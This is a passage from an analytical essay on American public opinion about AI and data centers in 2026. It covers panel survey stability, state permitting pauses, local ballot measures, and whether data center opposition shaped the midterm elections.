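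A modified version of Wride's argument could still be right. Someone who already disliked AI in February might not have connected it with a building planned for the edge of town until the local news did in April. That person's opinion of AI would stay the same while their opinion of data centers got worse.

The results by AI use are a weaker objection than they look. Heavy users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country, yet almost as likely to oppose a data center (60% and 64%). The APPC's press release presents this as the point where the benefit of familiarity stops. But suppose pessimists about AI are 30 points more likely than everyone else to oppose data centers. The difference in pessimism would then produce a difference in opposition of only

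0.30 × 25 = 7.5 points

The APPC found a difference of 4 points, with a margin of error of about ±9.5. Attitudes to AI could matter a good deal without showing up in that comparison. It would be more useful to break down opposition by the effect people expect AI to have on the country, but the August topline gives results only by party, age and AI use.

Dislike of AI probably helps make data centers less popular than warehouses, but concerns about bills and water probably did more to turn people against them in 2026. Levendusky suggests that bills and greater press coverage caused the jump in opposition. He also notes that driverless cars have both critics and fans, while few people outside the AI companies defend data centers. People who were undecided in February therefore probably heard mostly arguments against data centers that spring.

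### Pauses and bans

By August, Heatmap Pro had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that restricted or banned data centers. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) describes how Hill County, Texas, approved a one-year moratorium in May after several developers approached it within a few weeks. Residents testified against the projects for hours. Commissioner Jim Holcomb said that developers had "found a sweet spot" in a state with few regulations and little enforcement.

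New York became the first state to impose a pause on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, stopped the state from issuing certain environmental permits to data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expected the study to take about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline. It exempts data centers used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing and medical care.

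Developers whose applications New York already considered complete could still get permits during the state's pause on large data centers. Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in its opening line, which says no large data centers can be built in the state for up to a year. The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, covering data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but the Rockland County Business Journal expected Governor Hochul to veto it. In a Siena poll reported by Opinion Today, likely New York voters called the pause the right decision by 52% to 25%.

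Texas followed on 3 August, when Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the main state grid. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) says no project could move forward until the audit was complete. Companies had to disclose their tax breaks, their expected power and water use, and what they were doing about noise. The grid operator had requests for over 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record demand, and about 90% of that was for data centers. The research firm BloombergNEF expects data centers to use a little over 100 gigawatts by 2035, so many of the Texas projects will probably never be built.

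The Texas pause was narrower than it sounded. It exempted projects with their own power supply, according to TechSpot's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (2026), and the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the order "all hat and no cattle". Governor Abbott had also told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data center projects. But two advocacy groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after his order, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026).

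The regulator had resumed its reviews by 17 November, according to Foxhall's *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) reports that Abbott had by then lost the election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a new moratorium once she takes office in January.

Neither state's pause can explain much of the rise in the APPC's survey. Hochul signed her order five days before the summer wave ended, and Abbott ordered his audit two weeks after the wave ended.

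### The case for building

Supporters argue that the country needs data centers even if few people want to live beside one. Daniel Castro, ITIF's president, compares them to the highways that made cars useful, and says blocking them would reduce investment in America and weaken its national security. The Trump administration also argues that the country needs them to compete with China. Local supporters are more interested in the economy. In Gallup's April survey, 55% of people who favored a data center in their area mentioned jobs, and 13% mentioned tax revenue.

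Data centers do bring tax benefits, but these are smaller than they first appear because many states attract data centers by giving up other taxes. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data center investments was worth $1.9 billion in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Data centers*, which argues that property taxes make up for much of it. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, cites an estimate that Georgia loses $2.5 billion in a single year.

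Some of the industry's defenders think the public is wrong about the harm. *Panic! At the Data Center*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, blames the hostility mostly on "misinformation and social panic". Its main example is Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the richest counties in the country, which has had a large concentration of data centers for decades. But in September 2026 the county's board voted to pause new data center applications, according to a headline carried alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

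## How firm these opinions are, and whether they affect votes

Stability is whether people give the same answer when a pollster asks again, and salience is how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues. An opinion can be stable without being salient. For example, someone might give the same answer about daylight saving time every year for thirty years and never base a vote on it.

The APPC's repeated interviews are good evidence about how stable these opinions are. They can't show how important AI is to respondents, because none of the AI questions measured this. The best evidence on importance comes from other polls and the November 2026 midterm elections.

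### Answers made up on the spot

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that many survey respondents have no view on the issue and make up an answer on the spot. His evidence came from Americans who were asked the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 65% took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random.

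If many people answer questions about AI as if tossing a coin, the national percentages should hardly move when a survey is repeated, because random answers average out in a large sample. Individuals should switch answers often, with about as many going one way as the other. The steadiness of the APPC's national figures on AI's impact and on regulation is therefore not evidence against Converse.

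The August topline from the Annenberg Public Policy Center gives the change between the two full samples and the average change among the 1,241 people who answered both times. The brackets show the range of uncertainty due to chance for each change, in percentage points.

| | Spring | Summer | Change between waves | Change within the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose data centers in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |
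| Support data centers in their area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 (−10.8 to −3.1) | −7.1 (−10.1 to −4.0) |
| Government has done too little on AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Government has done too much on AI | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) | −0.6 (−3.1 to +1.9) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |

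When a range includes zero, chance alone could explain the change. Only the two changes on data centers pass that test.

Random answering can't explain the shift on data centers, because random answers don't all drift in one direction. At least some people must have been responding to something that happened between the interviews. For the other two opinions, averages can't show whether people answered at random, so we need to know how often individuals gave the same answer again.

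### What a correlation of 0.64 means

A test-retest correlation measures how closely people's answers in one wave match their own answers in the next. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and about 0 if the first answer doesn't help predict the second.

Suppose five people rate AI's impact from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The table shows their spring answers and two possible sets of summer answers.

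| | Spring | Summer, version A | Summer, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cal | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Eli | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The average is 3 every time. To get the correlation, take each person's distance from the average in the spring, multiply it by their distance in the summer, and add up the five results. In version A that gives

(−2 × 0) + (−1 × −1) + (0 × −2) + (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 6

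Perfectly repeated answers would have given 10, so the correlation is 6/10, or 0.6. Version B also comes to 0.6, even though all five people changed their answers in that version and only two did in version A. The correlation can't distinguish a few big changes from many small ones. It also isn't affected by a change that everyone shares, so if all five had raised their answers by the same amount, it would still be 1.

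In the APPC's panel, the correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for data centers. Both are far higher than they would be if everyone had answered at random.

Converse's theory can be used to make a rough estimate of how many people have fixed opinions. If some people always give the same answer, the rest answer at random, and both groups' answers are equally spread out, then the correlation equals the share of people with fixed answers. Under these assumptions, 64% had a fixed view of AI's impact and 55% had one about data centers.

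The 64% figure overstates a little how settled people's views of AI's impact are. It covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, because the APPC apparently left out anyone who was unsure of AI's impact in either wave, and those people presumably had the least settled views. If we count them as having no fixed view, the figure falls to about 56%. The data center figure covers all 1,241, so the two opinions may be about equally stable. People who pick "equally positive and negative" every time also count as having a fixed view, even if they do so out of habit.

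### Changed minds or careless answers

Converse's critics thought he was too hard on the public. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability in people's answers came from vague questions. A person whose real view lies between "somewhat negative" and "very negative" may choose one in March and the other in July without changing their mind or making anything up. Others click the wrong answer or are distracted when they read the question.

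A simple model separates this kind of noise from real change:

correlation = reliability × true stability

Reliability is how accurately the answers capture what people think, and true stability is how closely people's views in one wave match their views in the next. The 0.64 is the product of the two, so it could reflect noisy answers and no changed minds (0.64 × 1), perfectly accurate answers and many changed minds (1 × 0.64), or some of each (0.8 × 0.8). Two interviews aren't enough to tell which is right.

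A third interview could show whether the instability comes from noise or changed minds. If it is all noise, the correlation between the first and third interviews should still be 0.64, because noise doesn't build up over time. If it all comes from people changing their minds at a steady pace, the correlation should fall to 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.41. Converse had three interviews. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, so he attributed the instability to random answers rather than changing opinions.

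The APPC has published only two waves of AI questions, but one of its other results suggests that much of the change in people's answers is noise. When it asked people how much they had heard, read or seen about AI, the correlation between waves was just 0.56. The total amount a person has heard can't fall, so real change over four months should have been small and mostly upward. Some people may have answered only about recent weeks, but carelessness and vague answer options, such as "a great deal" and "a lot", probably caused much of the inconsistency. Even people's reports of how often they had used AI in the past month, which are about behavior rather than opinion, had a correlation of 0.66, barely higher than that of their predictions about the country.

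### The missing figure for regulation

The APPC published no correlation for its question on whether government had done too little, so nobody outside the center knows how stable individuals' answers were. The omission is unfortunate because the 65% figure from that question is the survey's most quoted policy finding, and hardly anyone admitted to being unsure.

The margin of error offers a clue, however. The more people switch, the noisier the average change becomes:

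margin = 1.96 × √(design effect × *v* / *n*)

Here *v* is the variance of the individual changes, where a move into the "too little" group counts as +1, a move out as −1 and no move as 0. When the average change is small, *v* nearly equals the share of people who moved. The margin was 3.7 points for 1,241 people. With the summer wave's design effect of 1.67, *v* is about 0.265, so roughly 27% of people moved, about 15% into the "too little" group and 12% out of it.

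If everyone had answered at random, with about a two-thirds chance of saying "too little" each time, around 44% would have switched. The answers on regulation were therefore far from random, but a sizable minority of people changed theirs within four months.

The same calculation for data centers gives a similar amount of switching, about 26%, but in a very different pattern, with around 19% moving into opposition and 7% moving out. These estimates could be off by several points, because the design effect for individual changes may differ from the one for the whole survey. An error of that size would be too small to explain the gap between the two data center figures.

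### Where AI ranks among voters' issues

When Navigator Research asked Americans in October 2026 to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21% chose AI, up from 7% in December 2025, 11% in August and 16% in September. AI rose more than any other issue on the list and drew level with crime and taxes. But more people chose inflation and the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%), and health care (41%). Most of AI's rise came after the APPC's summer interviews ended.

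When pollsters ask voters for a single issue, few name AI. An NBC News poll in October found that 3% of voters considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and AI came last with 1%, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

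These questions measure different things. If a hundred voters all put the cost of living first and AI second, a poll that asks for the top issue will find 0% for AI, and one that asks for the top five will find 100%. Asking only for the top issue identifies people's main concern but misses those ranked just below it. Asking about each issue separately may not show which ones matter most, because people can call everything important.

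NBC's exit poll took the second approach. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, reports that 56% of voters said AI and data centers had been crucial or a major factor when they chose a candidate for Congress. More voters said the same of government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). The five figures add up to 382%, so the average voter counted almost four of these five issues as crucial or major.

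An experiment just before the election shows how much question wording matters. In a poll that OpenAI paid for, the polling company TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them.

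OpenAI's obvious interest in a low number can't explain a 24-point gap between two halves of the same survey. The question "How much did it influence you?" implies that it did, and many people accept that. The yes-or-no version may understate the influence, since it makes a minor influence easy to dismiss.

| Question | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI drove your vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% |
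| Data centers the most important issue in your vote | TrueDot, late October | 3% |
| AI data centers the most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October | 3% |
| AI among the top five priorities for Washington | Navigator Research, October | 21% |
| AI and data centers a crucial factor in your vote | NBC exit poll | 23% |
| Data centers influenced your vote, after a yes-or-no question | TrueDot, late October | 33% |
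| AI and data centers a crucial or major factor | NBC exit poll | 56% |
| Data centers influenced your vote "a lot" or "some" | TrueDot, late October | 57% |

Voters can rank AI low and still want the industry regulated. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### What the exit polls found

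In the midterms, Democrats took control of both houses of Congress and won several governorships that Republicans had held.

NBC and CBS both reported exit polls in which 76% of voters opposed having a data center in their community. The two networks have shared an exit poll in past elections, so both figures may well come from the same interviews. The AP Voter Poll, a separate survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, also found about three-quarters opposed, and about a quarter of its respondents called AI data centers crucial to their vote. In the CBS figures that Lundry cites, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed.

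Accounts of the exit poll differ on what voters were rating when they called the subject a major factor. Lundry describes the subject as AI and data centers, while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers only to AI data centers. A voter who feared losing a job to a chatbot but had no view on data centers could say yes to the first version and no to the second. Neither version shows how much AI, apart from data centers, affected votes.

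Most opponents of local data centers voted for Democrats, according to CBS News (2026). Its Ohio exit poll found that most opponents there voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat running for Senate. But most Republicans also opposed local data centers and still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so the issue was not enough to make most of them vote for the other party.

### Dozens of towns vote on data centers

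Voters in some places could decide on data centers directly. Lundry, who built a website to track the results, counted 47 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 and received 73% of the roughly 260,000 total votes. The election site Ballotpedia used a narrower count of 41 measures, and the restrictive side won 40.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
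|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on having data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on tax breaks (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |

The side favoring restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Like the other procedural rules, that measure didn't mention data centers. Voters were much more eager to stop a data center than to add a step to the planning process.

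These results avoid some of the problems with polls. In most cases the voters were making a real decision, and a town that bans data centers gives up whatever taxes they would have paid. Agreement bias can't explain the results, because in 13 of the measures a "yes" meant allowing a data center, and "no" won all 13.

Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned four city council decisions to rezone land for data centers, by votes of about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. This suggests that their opposition was firm, or at least that they still resented the council.

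But data center measures usually reach a town's ballot because a developer has shown interest or residents have been angry enough to collect signatures. The 73% therefore comes from places where people were already arguing about the issue, and 260,000 votes is a tiny part of a national election. Voters can also reject a local project by a landslide while holding much milder views about the industry as a whole. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

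### Was it a data center election?

The day after the vote, Christian Britschgi argued in Reason that it was "the data center election after all." His main evidence was the local ballot measures and the exit poll in which a majority called AI data centers a crucial or major factor. Only 3% called them the top issue in another poll, but he argued that voters object to data centers mainly because they might raise electricity prices, so some of the anger about them shows up in polls as anger about the cost of living.

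Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), they suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry may have contributed to their losses.

Several races seem to support the view that opinions on data centers affect votes. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, Brown beat the Republican senator Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Husted had sponsored a bill meant to stop households from paying for data centers' grid connections, but the bill did not pass.

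In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Republican Senator Graham, whom her ads nicknamed "Data Center Darline" (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). In Pennsylvania, Paige Cognetti ran an ad comparing data center developers with the big companies that had once "left us with their mess to clean up" (Garekar, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, 2026). Her opponent, Rob Bresnahan, lost his seat. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) links a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's second congressional district to the same issue.

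A list of races like this is limited evidence because Democrats were also winning in places where data centers weren't the main topic. The party out of power usually gains in midterms, and this time many voters were unhappy with the president and the economy. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a late October survey of 3,915 likely voters, found that 60% disapproved of President Trump's performance and 46% called the economy poor. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters said they were voting to express opposition to Trump.

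Even some people who campaign on data centers put other causes of the election result first. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) begins with high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm pattern, all of which predicted a Democratic victory. Lundry calls the race an affordability election, in which data centers were the part that voters could see and, unlike the price of eggs, vote against.

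Newsweek tried to test the theory more systematically by scoring members of Congress on a scale from AI skeptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published, 13 were boosters. That figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters. The average Republican in Congress leaned toward the booster side on data centers, so many of the defeated Republicans would have been boosters even if no voter had cared about the issue. Newsweek also says that 60% of the five defeated Senate Republicans were boosters, which would be three, but it names only two. It may have counted Graham, whom it mentions for taking AI money, as the third.

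Democratic candidates who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis that Britschgi cites. This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the data center theory. He argues that by November nearly every candidate had turned against data centers, so attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. That is possible. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause and lost anyway. Or candidates in harder races may have been more willing to try a new issue, in which case the ads didn't hurt them. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, or rule out that the ads simply didn't work.

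### What the campaign money bought

The AI industry spent heavily on the election. Leading the Future, a political network, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Its backers include prominent Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Mills reports that its affiliated groups supported candidates in both parties, hoping to influence how government treats AI.

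*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn their money into victories. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) lost, and that the biggest general election bet failed in South Carolina. That bet was presumably on Graham, who received $4.5 million of AI money by Newsweek's count.

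Public First, which campaigns for AI regulation and is unrelated to the polling company of the same name, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". The group had an interest in saying so. But Republicans with no AI money were losing too, and the industry also backed Democrats, so its record with Republicans is only partial evidence. A fair test would compare the candidates the industry supported with similar candidates in similar districts whom it didn't support.

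On the other side, Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on ads against data centers, according to Newsweek. This differs somewhat from spending on AI regulation, since a candidate can oppose a data center without having a view on safety tests.

Neither sum was large for an election that cost nearly $12 billion. Leading the Future's $100 million was less than 1% of that. International Business Times' *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026) reports that Republican-aligned outside groups spent $360 million more than liberal ones and still lost several of the most expensive Senate races. It is therefore hardly surprising that a smaller amount of AI money also failed, and its failure doesn't prove that voters were rejecting AI.

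### When opinion and vote agree

Exit polls found that most opponents of data centers voted Democratic, but they would have done so even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. The polls therefore don't show that data centers won votes for Democrats.

The *National Pre-election Study* found a split of 53% for Democrats and 44% for Republicans in House races, and CBS found that 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed local data centers. If each party's voters opposed them at those rates, about 46 of every hundred voters would be opponents who voted Democratic and 27 would be opponents who voted Republican. Democrats would then win 63% of the opponents who chose a major party, but 29% of the other major-party voters. This 34-point gap would come entirely from Democrats' greater opposition to data centers.

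Voters can also adopt the opinions of a candidate they already support. A loyal Democrat who had long since decided how to vote may start to oppose data centers after hearing her candidate attack them for three months. This can't fully explain the backlash, because opposition in the APPC's panel rose at least as much among Republicans as among Democrats. But it could explain some of the difference between the parties on election day.

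People's opinions of data centers and their votes may also have the same cause. A family whose electricity bill has doubled might blame both the nearby data center and the party in power. Its vote would then match its opinion of data centers, but it might have voted the same way if the data center had never been built.

Asking voters for their reasons doesn't solve this problem. TrueDot's experiment showed that changing the wording can nearly double the share who say data centers influenced them, and people aren't especially good at knowing why they did something.

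Pollsters could interview the same people before and after they turned against data centers to see whether their voting plans changed. An experiment would be better: a campaign could send leaflets about data centers to randomly chosen precincts, send none to similar precincts, and compare the official results. With enough precincts, the campaign could tell whether a difference came from the leaflets or from chance.
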